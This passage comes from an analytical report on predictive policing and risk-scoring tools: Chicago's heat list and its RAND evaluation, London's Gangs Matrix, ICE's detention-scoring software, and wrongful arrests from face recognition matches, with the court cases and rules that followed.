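An operations centre at police headquarters reviewed the ranking and changed it using the department's own intelligence. The plan was to list each district's 20 highest-scoring people and everyone whose score was at the cap. On 26 March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list, described them as "persons of interest", and left its 22 district commanders to decide what to do about them.

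Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute. They held 43 interviews with commanders or their deputies, covering every district, and watched 48 presentations at the department's regular performance meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 presentations. In nine others, senior officers gave some advice about it. One suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences, which led to immediate release, and to look for ways of detaining them for longer. The researchers saw no follow-up. In most districts the programme consisted of telling officers to visit listed people or to talk to them if they noticed them. One district sent letters warning people that they were in danger and offering help, but that district accounted for less than 5% of the list.

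### No detectable effect on violence

The researchers first looked for a citywide effect, using a time-series model that accounts for seasonal patterns and past trends in monthly homicides and tests whether the numbers changed when the programme started. With the start set at April 2013, the model estimated a statistically significant drop of 3.9 homicides a month, against an average of 38. They then ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation with false start dates. Each of the six preceding months also produced a significant drop, and the one for February 2013 was larger, at 6.3. Homicides had been falling before the list existed, so the researchers did not credit the list with the decline.

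The city-wide homicide total was a poor measure of the list's effect. Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list began, and three of the victims were on it. Saving all three would have lowered the total by less than 1%. It was also hard to predict who would be killed. A listed person was 233 times more likely to be killed than a resident with no criminal record, yet more than 99% of listed people survived the year.

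The researchers needed a comparison group to measure the list's effect on individuals. The cleanest test would have been to assign people to the list at random, but the department refused. If it had followed its own selection rule, they could have compared people just above the cut-off with almost identical people just below it. But districts with few high-risk residents had listed people with lower scores, and the operations centre had left off some people with higher ones.

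That overlap also allowed propensity-score weighting. The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They used each person's age, race, sex, arrests, police contacts and risk score to estimate the probability *p* that someone with that record would be on the list, then weighted each person by *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone with a 20% chance of being listed counts as a quarter of a person, and someone with an 80% chance counts as four. After weighting, the unlisted group averaged 18 past arrests, compared with 11 before weighting and 19 in the listed group. Its effective sample size was about 273. Its average risk score was still lower than the listed group's (209 against 269), so the researchers used a regression to adjust for the remaining difference.

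| Outcome in the following year | Odds for listed people relative to the matched group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.33 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Any weapon outcome | 1.18 | 0.58 |

A value of 1 means no difference. The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot or killed, but the estimates are imprecise. Going by the standard error for shooting victims, the data are compatible with anything from a cut in the odds of about 60% to a rise of about 75%. The study cannot rule out a useful protective effect, but there is little reason to expect one, since most listed people received nothing more than extra police contact.

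### Nine arrests for shootings

The only significant result was that listed people had 2.88 times the odds of being arrested for a shooting compared with the matched group (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 6.7). The estimate is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched group. If the groups were the same size, the listed group's arrest rate would be less than double the matched group's, so much of the estimate comes from the regression adjustment. The researchers tested five outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and the list affected none of them, at least one result this strong would occur about 7% of the time.

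If the increase was real, being listed might have provoked people into violence. Some crime-prevention programmes have backfired in this way. Saunders and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because commanders who were frank about the programme's other problems never mentioned a surge in shootings. They tried to check whether the shootings behind the arrests took place before or after the list appeared, but had dates for only five of the nine. Four of those five came after the list, as did 60 of 68 in the unweighted comparison pool, so the dates did not show whether being listed had provoked violence.

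Extra police contact accounted for about 1% of the effect on shooting arrests in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Listed people had about 50% higher odds of having at least one "contact card", the record an officer makes of an encounter. Some of this difference may only reflect officers filling in more cards for people they had orders to contact.

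The police department's explanation to the researchers was that officers looked at the people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. This would raise arrests for shootings without changing how many people were shot or increasing contact on the street. The department had no obvious reason to invent this account, so it is good evidence that officers used the list in this way, but it does not establish how many of the nine arrests resulted from that use.

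Selection could also explain the pattern. The operations centre used human intelligence to decide which high-scoring people to list. If its analysts kept people they suspected of current violence and dropped those who had settled down, listed people would be arrested more often even if detectives never used the list. The weighting could not correct for suspicions the data did not record. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their method reduces this kind of bias without eliminating it. Their paper contains both readings, since they concluded in the results section that listed people were more likely to be arrested regardless of the added contact, and in the discussion that the list itself had raised the probability of arrest.

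By the department's account, a score for finding potential murder victims was being used within a year to look for people who shoot others. Officers were still using it as a lead, and the researchers suggested that it might have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators. But they counted arrests rather than convictions, so a false arrest would have raised the figure as much as a correct one.

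### From 426 names to 399,412 scores

The Chicago Police Department responded on 17 August 2016, five days after the study appeared online. In *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), it called the findings "no longer relevant" and wrote that RAND had tested the first version of the model and only the first few months of the programme. The department said it was now using version 5, which it called more than three times as accurate, and that every district was now making "custom notifications" (home visits by police, community members and social service staff).

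RAND's researchers said themselves that they had not tested the model's accuracy. The Illinois Institute of Technology reported that in a later version, 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a large improvement on the first list, where 6.8% were victims of a shooting or arrested for one within a year, although the periods differ. Still, 71% of the highest-ranked people were not involved, and the 29% combines victims with offenders. A more accurate model of this kind would not have told an officer whether the person at the door was a victim or an offender. It also would not have changed RAND's finding that the department gave commanders a list and almost no instructions.

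The Chicago Office of Inspector General, which audits city departments, reviewed the last two versions of the model in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The programme had become far larger than the one RAND studied. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, because the department now scored everyone with at least one arrest in a four-year period. Someone arrested for speeding could have a score, but someone who had been shot and never arrested could not, since the police had no identification number for victims.

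All sworn officers could see the scores on an internal dashboard. From March 2015 officers also wrote them into arrest reports, so any outside agency with access to the reports could read them. The Cook County Sheriff's Office signed a data-sharing agreement in July 2015. The police sometimes sent prosecutors records that contained defendants' scores, and emails to the mayor's office about shootings sometimes mentioned whether the victim or offender had a score. Senior police staff wrongly told the auditors that no outside agency had access. The outside agencies received no guidelines on using the scores, and the department did not monitor how they used them.

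Some written rules tied the score to coercive action. District commanders could use it as one of ten possible criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. Under another order, people who had received a custom notification, a visit that offered help, could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again, even if they had no convictions. Several police officials, including a bureau chief, told the auditors that the department intended the model only for the notifications. They were apparently unaware of the department's directives on its other uses.

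Many officers also misunderstood the score. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people who had one were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer thought that all of them were. In fact, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. The only training material for commanders described version 3 of the model and listed an input that version 5 no longer used. The scores did not change from August 2016 until January 2019, so they did not reflect recent arrests or years of staying out of trouble. Some records showed people committing crimes after their date of death.

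The press release had cited "repeated quantitative evaluations" of the model's accuracy, but the auditors found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department was already using version 5 when RAND published its study of version 1, which let officials dismiss the result without producing one for the current system. Any agency that revises its software faster than evaluators can publish can dismiss their findings in the same way.

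Auditors can use documents, databases and interviews to establish who had access, what the directives permitted and what officials believed. The inspector general did not compare outcomes for people with and without scores, so wrote only that listed people "may" have faced harsher charges, and nobody has counted how many did.

The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after spending $3.8 million in federal grants on the models. The funding had run out at the end of September. In January 2019 the department had no plan for continuing without the grant or the institute, and by August it had still not received the algorithm. The programme most likely ended because the department had lost its funding and its partner. The auditors had to recommend separately that the department delete the scores from its databases and cut off outside access.

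### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police similarly listed victims and offenders together in the Gangs Violence Matrix, which it set up after riots in 2011 to identify people at risk of committing or suffering gang violence. The matrix held names, dates of birth and home addresses. According to Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*, officers gave each person a traffic-light risk rating based on arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including social media activity.

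After Amnesty International raised concerns, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation in October 2017 and issued an enforcement notice in November 2018. The regulator's later account, *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, accepts that the database had a valid purpose but says the police used it unlawfully. They failed to distinguish properly between victims and offenders and shared the data more widely than necessary. This could distress a disproportionate number of young Black men. OnLondon's *Met Police slammed for multiple and serious failures* quotes the notice's criticism that the database had lacked "effective central governance" for several years.

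Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner at the time, said people needed to know that a listing would not damage their chances of getting housing or a job. Her statement shows that the regulator took this danger seriously, but it is weak evidence of how many people lost a home or a job. Data protection law does not require a regulator to trace such losses before finding a breach, and the notice referred to a "risk of damage or distress". If a housing officer sees a red rating, it can affect a tenancy without any police officer making a decision, and the tenant may never learn why.

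The notice gave the police six months to comply. They removed 374 people from the Matrix, BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* reported, but insisted that it had saved lives. A separate review by London's mayor made nine recommendations. In 2022 the force settled a court challenge by the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK, and accepted that its operation of the Matrix had breached the right to private life. It discontinued the Matrix in 2024. The database continued for more than five years after the regulator's finding, but the notice had already shortened the list, which RAND's evaluation did not do in Chicago.

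### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used criminal histories and other police data to list people it expected to break the law, and sent deputies to their homes. Reporters at the *Tampa Bay Times* found in 2020 that the programme had targeted almost 1,000 people in five years. Deputies visited one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times between September 2019 and January 2020. They often had no warrant and no evidence of a specific crime, and they sometimes fined families for things such as overgrown grass. Deputies needed no new suspicion to return, because being on the list was reason enough for a visit.

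Reporters look for the worst cases, so their account does not show what a typical person on the list experienced. It was still strong enough evidence of the practice for four residents to sue. The case ended in December 2024 with a $105,000 payment, and the sheriff's office admitted that it had violated the residents' constitutional rights.

### ICE's detention score

The Risk Classification Assessment used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has dealt with detention from the start, so using it for detention did not expand its original purpose. When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, it must decide whether to hold that person while the case proceeds. The law requires detention for some groups, such as people convicted of certain crimes. ICE may detain most others, release them on bond (a deposit of at least $1,500) or release them on conditions. Its regulations call for a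 case-by-case decision about flight risk and danger to the public.

The Obama administration tested the software in 2012 and introduced it nationally in January 2013, hoping to reduce detention. The program used database records and interview answers to rate a person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. It then recommended one of four actions: detain without bond, detain with bond, let a supervisor decide, or release. The officer recorded agreement or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, describe the program as a "nudge", a default meant to steer officers towards leniency while leaving them free to reject it.

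The software's default was never very lenient. From July 2012 to December 2013, it recommended release in about 1,500 of more than 200,000 cases nationally, or 0.6%, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). The American Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015) reports that ICE detained 80% of the people it arrested in fiscal 2013.

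Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained scoring rules and training materials for the software through records requests and a lawsuit, and published them in *Manipulating Risk*. Administrators could change the result by adjusting the points for each factor, the severity grade of each crime, the thresholds between low, medium and high, or the recommendation attached to each combination of ratings. ICE used 19 versions between 2012 and 2016.

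Two of the changes had the largest effects. In February 2015 the Obama administration rewrote the scoring to match its new enforcement priorities. Flight risk had depended on factors such as family ties, a stable address and length of residence. It now depended mainly on when the person had entered the country, and recent arrivals could no longer score low. Some minor crimes, such as drug possession, moved up to medium risk, and the software stopped recommending bond for anyone. In June 2017, under the Trump administration, it also stopped recommending release.

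Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, traced the effect in 33,413 cases from ICE's New York City field office. The table covers the people ICE could legally release, and some of its shares are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Year | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 22% | 19% |
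| 2014 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| 2015 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| 2016 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 2017 | 97% | 0% | 2% |
| 2018 | 98% | 0% | 2% |

Most of the change came in 2015, two years before the notorious change of 2017. Bond and release together accounted for 40% of these cases in 2014 and 8% a year later. By 2017 few people were still being released, and they were mainly people the software rated low on both scales. ICE released 50% to 70% of that group before February 2015, 30% to 40% afterwards, and less than 5% under Trump.

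These before-and-after comparisons are weaker than they look, because the people changed along with the software. The office handled about half as many such cases in 2015 as in 2014, under priorities that singled out recent arrivals. The ratings also changed, so someone with the same history could be low-risk in 2014 and medium-risk in 2015, and comparing "low-risk" people across the two years means comparing different groups. A better test would run the same case files through both versions and count the recommendations that changed. This would show how the rules affected the software's recommendations, but not how they affected officers' decisions.

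### Officers who overruled the software

The public learned of the 2017 change a year later from a Reuters investigation by Mica Rosenberg and Reade Levinson. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change and said staff could still override the recommendation. According to the ABA Journal, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it had made the change to align ICE's processes with a presidential order on immigration enforcement. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of releasing people while their cases were pending.

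Reuters also reported that the number of people without a criminal record whom ICE booked into detention had tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool* (2018) attributed the tripling to the software change, but the dates do not support this. In February 2017 the administration told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, so ICE began arresting many more people without records months before it altered the program. More arrests produce more detainees even if the decision in each case stays the same.

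Officers' behaviour changed before the software did. ICE recorded how often the final decision departed from the software's recommendation. Koulish and Evans found that for people in New York rated a low danger to the public, this override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. It dropped quickly when the new version arrived in June, because the software now recommended what officers were already doing. The timing is good evidence that officers received the order to detain before the software was changed to reflect it. The override rate is poor evidence of how many people the old version would have kept out of detention had it stayed in place, because it includes people whom the software had already advised detaining and so doesn't measure how much a recommendation to release still restrained officers.

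Before the recommendation was removed in June 2017, an officer who wanted to detain a person rated low on both scales had to disagree with the software and give reasons. Afterwards, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union, an officer who wanted to release someone had to override the program by hand. The organisation sued over the change in 2020.

The earlier versions had moved in the same direction for a less political reason. ICE judged the software by how often officers overrode it, and treated each disagreement as a defect to repair. Koulish and Calvo analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that, in an early version, officers rejected 33% of low danger ratings and 18% of high ones. By 2016, after many edits, they rejected 20% of low ratings and under 2% of high ones. The agency had reduced disagreement mostly by changing the program to match its officers' decisions.

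Automation bias would have led officers to release more people, but they used their authority to disagree with the software mainly to detain people. Human review protects the person under review only when the reviewer is no more likely than the software to choose coercion.

Koulish and Calvo call this pattern "punitive bias" and tried to separate it from ordinary differences between cases. Their decomposition splits the gap between two disagreement rates into a part explained by measured factors, such as an office's caseload, and an unexplained remainder. The remainder was 4.7 points of a 14.9-point gap in the early version and 9.9 points of an 18.6-point gap in the 2016 version. Some of it may be prejudice against release, and some may come from facts that an officer knew but the database lacked.

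The most suggestive evidence comes from a single week. On Monday 26 September 2016 the union representing ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers rejected 43.5% of low danger ratings on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday, compared with 26% over the surrounding 44 days, although the software had not changed. Something outside the case files evidently caused the increase, but it may not have been the endorsement, since two days are a small sample and the first presidential debate took place on the Monday evening.

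## Court cases: arrests made on face recognition matches

ICE officers overruled their software when it recommended release, but detectives have sometimes relied on face recognition matches against their own department's rules. Many American police forces have a written rule that a match is only a lead. People who were wrongly arrested have sued, and their lawsuits have made police notes, warrant applications and policies public, so outsiders can see how the rule worked in practice.

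The complaint in a lawsuit sets out what the plaintiff's lawyers allege. If the defendant asks for early dismissal, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Findings come later, after both sides have exchanged evidence, and few face recognition cases have got that far. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the people arrested, wrote in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) that the earlier cases had either settled or not yet reached the exchange of evidence.

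### How a search ranks faces

A face search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, called a template, and compares it with templates made from photographs of known people, such as arrest or driving licence pictures. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring photographs as a list of candidates, sometimes dozens or hundreds of them.

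Face recognition software ranks the people in a database by how much they resemble the person in the probe image, so an innocent person comes first if the culprit is not in the database. If he is in it, his picture may be well down the list because it is old, or because the probe image is dark or shows him from the side. A list of 50 candidates includes at least 49 innocent people. An agency can set a minimum score so that some searches return nobody.

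Larger databases contain more lookalikes. Florida's system, run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could search it, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that ACLU lawyers filed for Robert Dillon. Police had arrested Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, after a search that an officer described as a "93% match".

The 93% is a similarity score, which measures how close two templates are on a scale the software's designers chose. The chance that the two pictures show the same person also depends on how often strangers score that high and on whether the culprit is in the database. Suppose the database of 38.5 million pictures includes the culprit in half of all searches, and the culprit's picture scores 93 or more in 90% of those. Searches then return an average of 0.45 correct faces at that score. The number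 of wrong faces depends on how often strangers reach 93.

| Strangers who score 93 or more | Wrong faces per search | Chance that a face scoring 93 or more is the culprit's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3.85 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.385 | 54% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0385 | 92% |

The rates are invented, and the calculation treats every image as a different person. An officer who reads "93% match" in an email cannot tell which row applies. The same software might belong in the last row with a passport photograph as the probe image and in the first row with a blurred still. Tests have also repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour, women, the old and the young, according to the ACLU of Florida.

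### The "lead only" rule

Police forces know about these limits. The Jacksonville Beach Police Department, which arrested Dillon, has a written order that results are "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must not act solely on them. According to News From The States, T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, said that if a detective offered him a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". Detroit conceded in court that a match can neither identify a suspect nor supply probable cause. According to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, companies remind police in nearly every user agreement for face recognition that a match is a starting point.

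The Jacksonville Beach order forbids officers from acting "solely" on a match, but Dillon's lawyers say that it does not specify what else an officer needs before asking for a warrant. An officer can therefore comply by adding evidence that itself depends on the match, usually from a photo lineup. Police put the candidate's picture among five others, called fillers, and ask a witness to pick the culprit.

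A lineup is much weaker evidence when software chose the suspect. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect found in some unrelated way 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. But the software selects innocent people because they look like the culprit, while police choose the fillers to look like the suspect. The witness might pick such a lookalike 50% of the time, in which case a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.2. For a face from the second row of the table, a pick would raise the probability of guilt from 10% to 41% in the ordinary lineup, but only to 12% in the lineup with the lookalike.

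In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU had counted by mid-2026, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup of this kind. The warrant application would then contain two identifications that seemed separate but came from the same error.

### Robert Dillon in Florida

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. The restaurant's manager told police that the man was a regular customer. According to the complaint, an officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen, and the investigating officer circulated the pictures to other agencies. A sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a face recognition search and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was a 93% match.

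The investigating officer then telephoned Dillon. As Dillon remembers the call, he said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and the officer answered that he was convinced it was Dillon. Police showed six photographs to the manager, who wrote that she was 100% sure about Dillon's. She had not seen or heard everything that happened that night, and police never showed the photographs to the girl. The officer also asked for number-plate records of Dillon's two vehicles, but no plate reader in the county had recorded either one on the day of the crime or the days just before and after.

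Nothing more happened for six months. In July 2024 the officer applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. Dillon's lawyers allege that the application included the 93% match and the manager's identification but left out the telephone call, the number-plate search, the distance and her remark about a regular customer. Police arrested Dillon at home in August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

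Some of the allegations are better supported than others. Dillon's lawyers quote the officer's notes, the warrant application, the department's order and the manager's signed statement, and the defendants could hardly dispute that those words exist. The lawyers plead other points only "upon information and belief", meaning that they expect to prove them but cannot yet document them. One of these is that the sergeant's email did not warn that a match was only a lead. The officer's reasons for omitting facts are also unproven. The omitted evidence varied in strength too. The number-plate search that found nothing was weak evidence of innocence, because the readers cover only some roads and Dillon could have travelled in another car. It was much harder to explain how Dillon could be a regular customer when he lived five hours away, and the officer could have asked the restaurant for footage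 of the customer's earlier visits.

### Osorio and the limits of a warrant

A Kentucky judge has gone furthest in turning the departments' rule into law, by letting a wrongful-arrest suit proceed. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his lawyers' allegation that the detective relied solely on a face recognition match, which the department's policy allows only as a lead. The detective denies wrongdoing.

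In early November 2026 the federal judge, Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages suits unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established, and the detective had argued that no such law covered his conduct.

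A judge's signature on a warrant usually protects the officer who asked for it, but not if the officer knowingly or recklessly left out facts that would have changed the judge's decision. Courts test this by adding the missing facts to the application and considering whether probable cause remains. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

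The ruling is strong on the law, but it establishes no facts because Meredith had to accept Osorio's account as true. The detective may yet prove that he had other evidence. Other trial judges do not have to follow the ruling, and it leaves open what counts as corroboration. An officer who adds a photo lineup, as happened in Dillon's case and the Detroit cases, can argue that the match is corroborated.

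Criminal courts can enforce the same limit by excluding evidence. In Ohio, police used a match from the company Clearview AI to obtain a warrant to search the apartment of a man named Tolbert, where they found a handgun. Prosecutors charged him with murder. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert* reports that his lawyers compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot establish probable cause by itself. The trial judge agreed and suppressed everything found in the search. Prosecutors appealed. A brief published by NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, attributes the lack of probable cause to false statements in the detective's warrant application.

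Suppressing evidence may let a guilty person go free, and the match in Tolbert's case may have been right. Lawsuits by innocent people reach a court only after the harm, and the police force pays any damages. Suppression can make prosecutors lose the case, which gives detectives a more immediate reason to corroborate a match before they apply for a warrant.

### Angela Lipps and arrests at a distance

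In July 2025 police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, who suspected her of bank fraud there after face recognition software picked her out. She spent five months in jail. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, writes that she had proof she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud and had never been to North Dakota. The authorities released her in the northern winter in the summer clothes she had been wearing when arrested.

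Vagle, a law professor, argues in a law review essay that police put aside slow, expensive investigation in favour of a quick answer from a machine. The outcome supports this, because a few checks of where Lipps had been would have ended the case. But the essay does not establish what the Fargo detectives knew or did. The city now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face recognition match.

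Lipps is one of at least five people in the ACLU's complaint whom police arrested for crimes committed hundreds of miles away or in another state. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Jacksonville's sheriff had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina and held him for nearly three months over a stolen car, though the face recognition match was his only known connection to the city. According to the ACLU of Florida, he lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

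Large databases make such cases more likely. A detective who searches local arrest records finds local people, but a statewide or national search can return lookalikes who live far away. Investigators should trust a match less when the person lives far from the crime, since most people commit crimes near where they live or in places they visit. Distance also makes a false match more harmful, because the arrested person may wait in jail for transfer to a place where nobody knows them.

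### Detroit: Williams, Woodruff and the new rules

Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests. They arrested Michael Oliver in 2019, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, each after a face recognition match and then a photo lineup.

Officers took Williams from his home in front of his family over a theft from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, relates that he spent a night in custody before officers showed him two pictures from the shop's cameras, and that he told them: "No, this is not me." The city paid him $300,000 in a settlement in June 2024 and agreed to change its rules:

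- Police may not arrest anyone solely on a face recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one.
- Police may not put a candidate in a lineup without independent, reliable evidence that connects that person to the crime.
- Officers must train in the technology's risks, including its higher rate of errors for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

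A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The first two rules fix the weakness in the word "solely", because a lineup built on a match no longer counts as a separate reason for arrest. When the ACLU wrote its brief in late 2024, it knew of no other police department with equal protections. By mid-2026, its lawyers had written that Indiana also barred arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

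There is little public evidence that Detroit's detectives follow the rules. None of the publicly known wrongful arrests there happened after the settlement, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because such arrests often take years to become public. The results of the audit and a sample of recent warrant applications would be much better evidence.

No such rule was in place when police arrested Woodruff at home for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and getting her children ready for school, and she spent 10 hours in jail. Police had run a face recognition search on video from a petrol station and put her photograph in a lineup, and the victim picked her. The ACLU wrote that the mistake was obvious to the investigating officer as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody.

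Woodruff sued the officer. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Levy, 2025) ended the case on 5 August 2025. The judge, Judith Levy, had the evidence in front of her, unlike Meredith. She called the arrest troubling but dismissed the case for two reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. The lawyer planned to appeal.

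The ACLU had argued that the lineup was too suggestive to be reliable and so could not supply probable cause. The central question was whether the victim's pick counted as an ordinary identification, which would give the officer good grounds for a warrant, or mostly repeated the software's choice, which would leave her with little more than the match. The statistical argument favours the ACLU, but probable cause requires much less than proof of guilt, and courts judge an officer by what she knew at the time.

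Detroit's current rules are stricter than the constitutional minimum as Levy applied it. Woodruff's arrest would now break those rules, but in a city without them, a person can be matched, picked from a lineup and jailed in the same way and still lose in court.

### How many wrongful arrests

| Person arrested | Police force seeking the arrest | Year | After the match | Time held | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
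| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 2019 | An officer compared the pictures | 10 days | Settled |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | 2019 | Lineup | 3 days | Settled |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | 2020 | Lineup | 30 hours | Settled, with new rules |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | 2023 | Lineup | 10 hours | Dismissed in 2025 |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | 2024 | Lineup | One night | Filed in 2026 |
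| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky | 2024 | Nothing, he alleges | In jail, length unclear | May proceed |

The ACLU's count stood at 15 in June 2026, and two more cases bring the total to at least 17. The count appears not to include Osorio, since Kentucky is missing from the ACLU of Florida's list of states. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, described another Jacksonville arrest in September. Deputies handcuffed a supermarket assistant manager in front of his customers and charged him with trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online, which he had not done.

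The count includes only cases that became public, often long after the arrest. The ACLU's lawyers give the months of arrest and first public report for 12 of the arrests in its complaint. Six became public within eight months, and the other six took 11 months or more. Maryland's arrest of Kimberlee Williams took almost five years to become public. More arrests from 2025 and 2026 are therefore likely to become public.

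Some wrongful arrests made on face recognition matches may never come to light. *The Washington Post* obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition in 15 states, and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about it. The rule that a match is only a lead may even encourage this. If a match is not evidence, a detective can leave it out of the report and cite only the lineup, so the defendant has no reason to question how police found them. People who pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail would also be missing from a count of known cases.

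Definitions also affect which cases are listed. Fan (2025) describes how a company's face recognition program wrongly matched Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr to an armed robber. Police arrested Murphy in Texas, which is not among the states the ACLU of Florida lists. Fan proposes updating the probable cause standard for such identifications, requiring prosecutors to tell defendants about them before trial, and allowing experts to explain errors in these identifications to juries.

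### The police case for face recognition

Police argue that face recognition identifies suspects whom detectives would otherwise never find, and that a few bad arrests reflect bad detective work. James O'Neill, then New York City's police commissioner, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 searches the previous year, which led to 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests.

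Those figures show the software working as a source of leads. About three-quarters of the requests produced no possible match, and a little over half of the possible matches led to an arrest. Without the software, an investigation would often have ended when nobody could identify the person in a security camera picture, so even one arrest for every seven searches could matter a great deal to victims. Detroit's police chief also indicated that the software could not replace an investigation, saying in 2020 that detectives who used it alone would fail to solve 95% to 97% of cases.

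The department reported 998 arrests, but not how many ended in convictions or how many of the suspects detectives would have found without face recognition. If 1% of those arrests had been mistakes, New York alone would have had about ten wrongful arrests in a year, and the public record would look much as it does now. The department used to say that it knew of no false arrest from a match in the city, but that changed after police arrested Trevis Williams there in April 2025. A useful test would follow a random sample of matches, including the ones detectives dropped, and record which suspects other evidence confirmed or cleared.

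Careless officers are partly to blame for the errors, since checking Dillon's or Lipps's whereabouts would have prevented the arrests. But blaming them is a less convincing defence of a rule that lets those same officers choose the corroboration. Dillon's officer requested an independent check, the number-plate search, and applied for the warrant anyway. EU law has a similar weakness, since it bars police from taking harmful legal decisions based *solely* on this kind of biometric search.

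### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by ICE and border agents, removes most of the steps between a match and an arrest. The news site 404 Media revealed it in June 2025. An agent photographs someone in the street, and the app compares the face with a government collection of about 200 million images. It can return a name, a date of birth, a nationality and any deportation order. The agent can then detain the person on the spot, without a detective assembling a file or a judge reading a warrant application first.

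In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described an apparent match in their face recognition app as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner. His account is second-hand and he was a political opponent of the administration, so it is weaker evidence than a written instruction. If it is accurate, ICE has adopted the opposite of the rule that a match is only an investigative lead.

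The Department of Homeland Security has called the app a lawful tool for checking identity and immigration status, with a deliberately high matching threshold and searches limited to certain border records. A high threshold reduces wrong matches, but the department's description does not cover the issue Thompson raised, which is how much weight an agent should give a match when the person produces a document that contradicts it.

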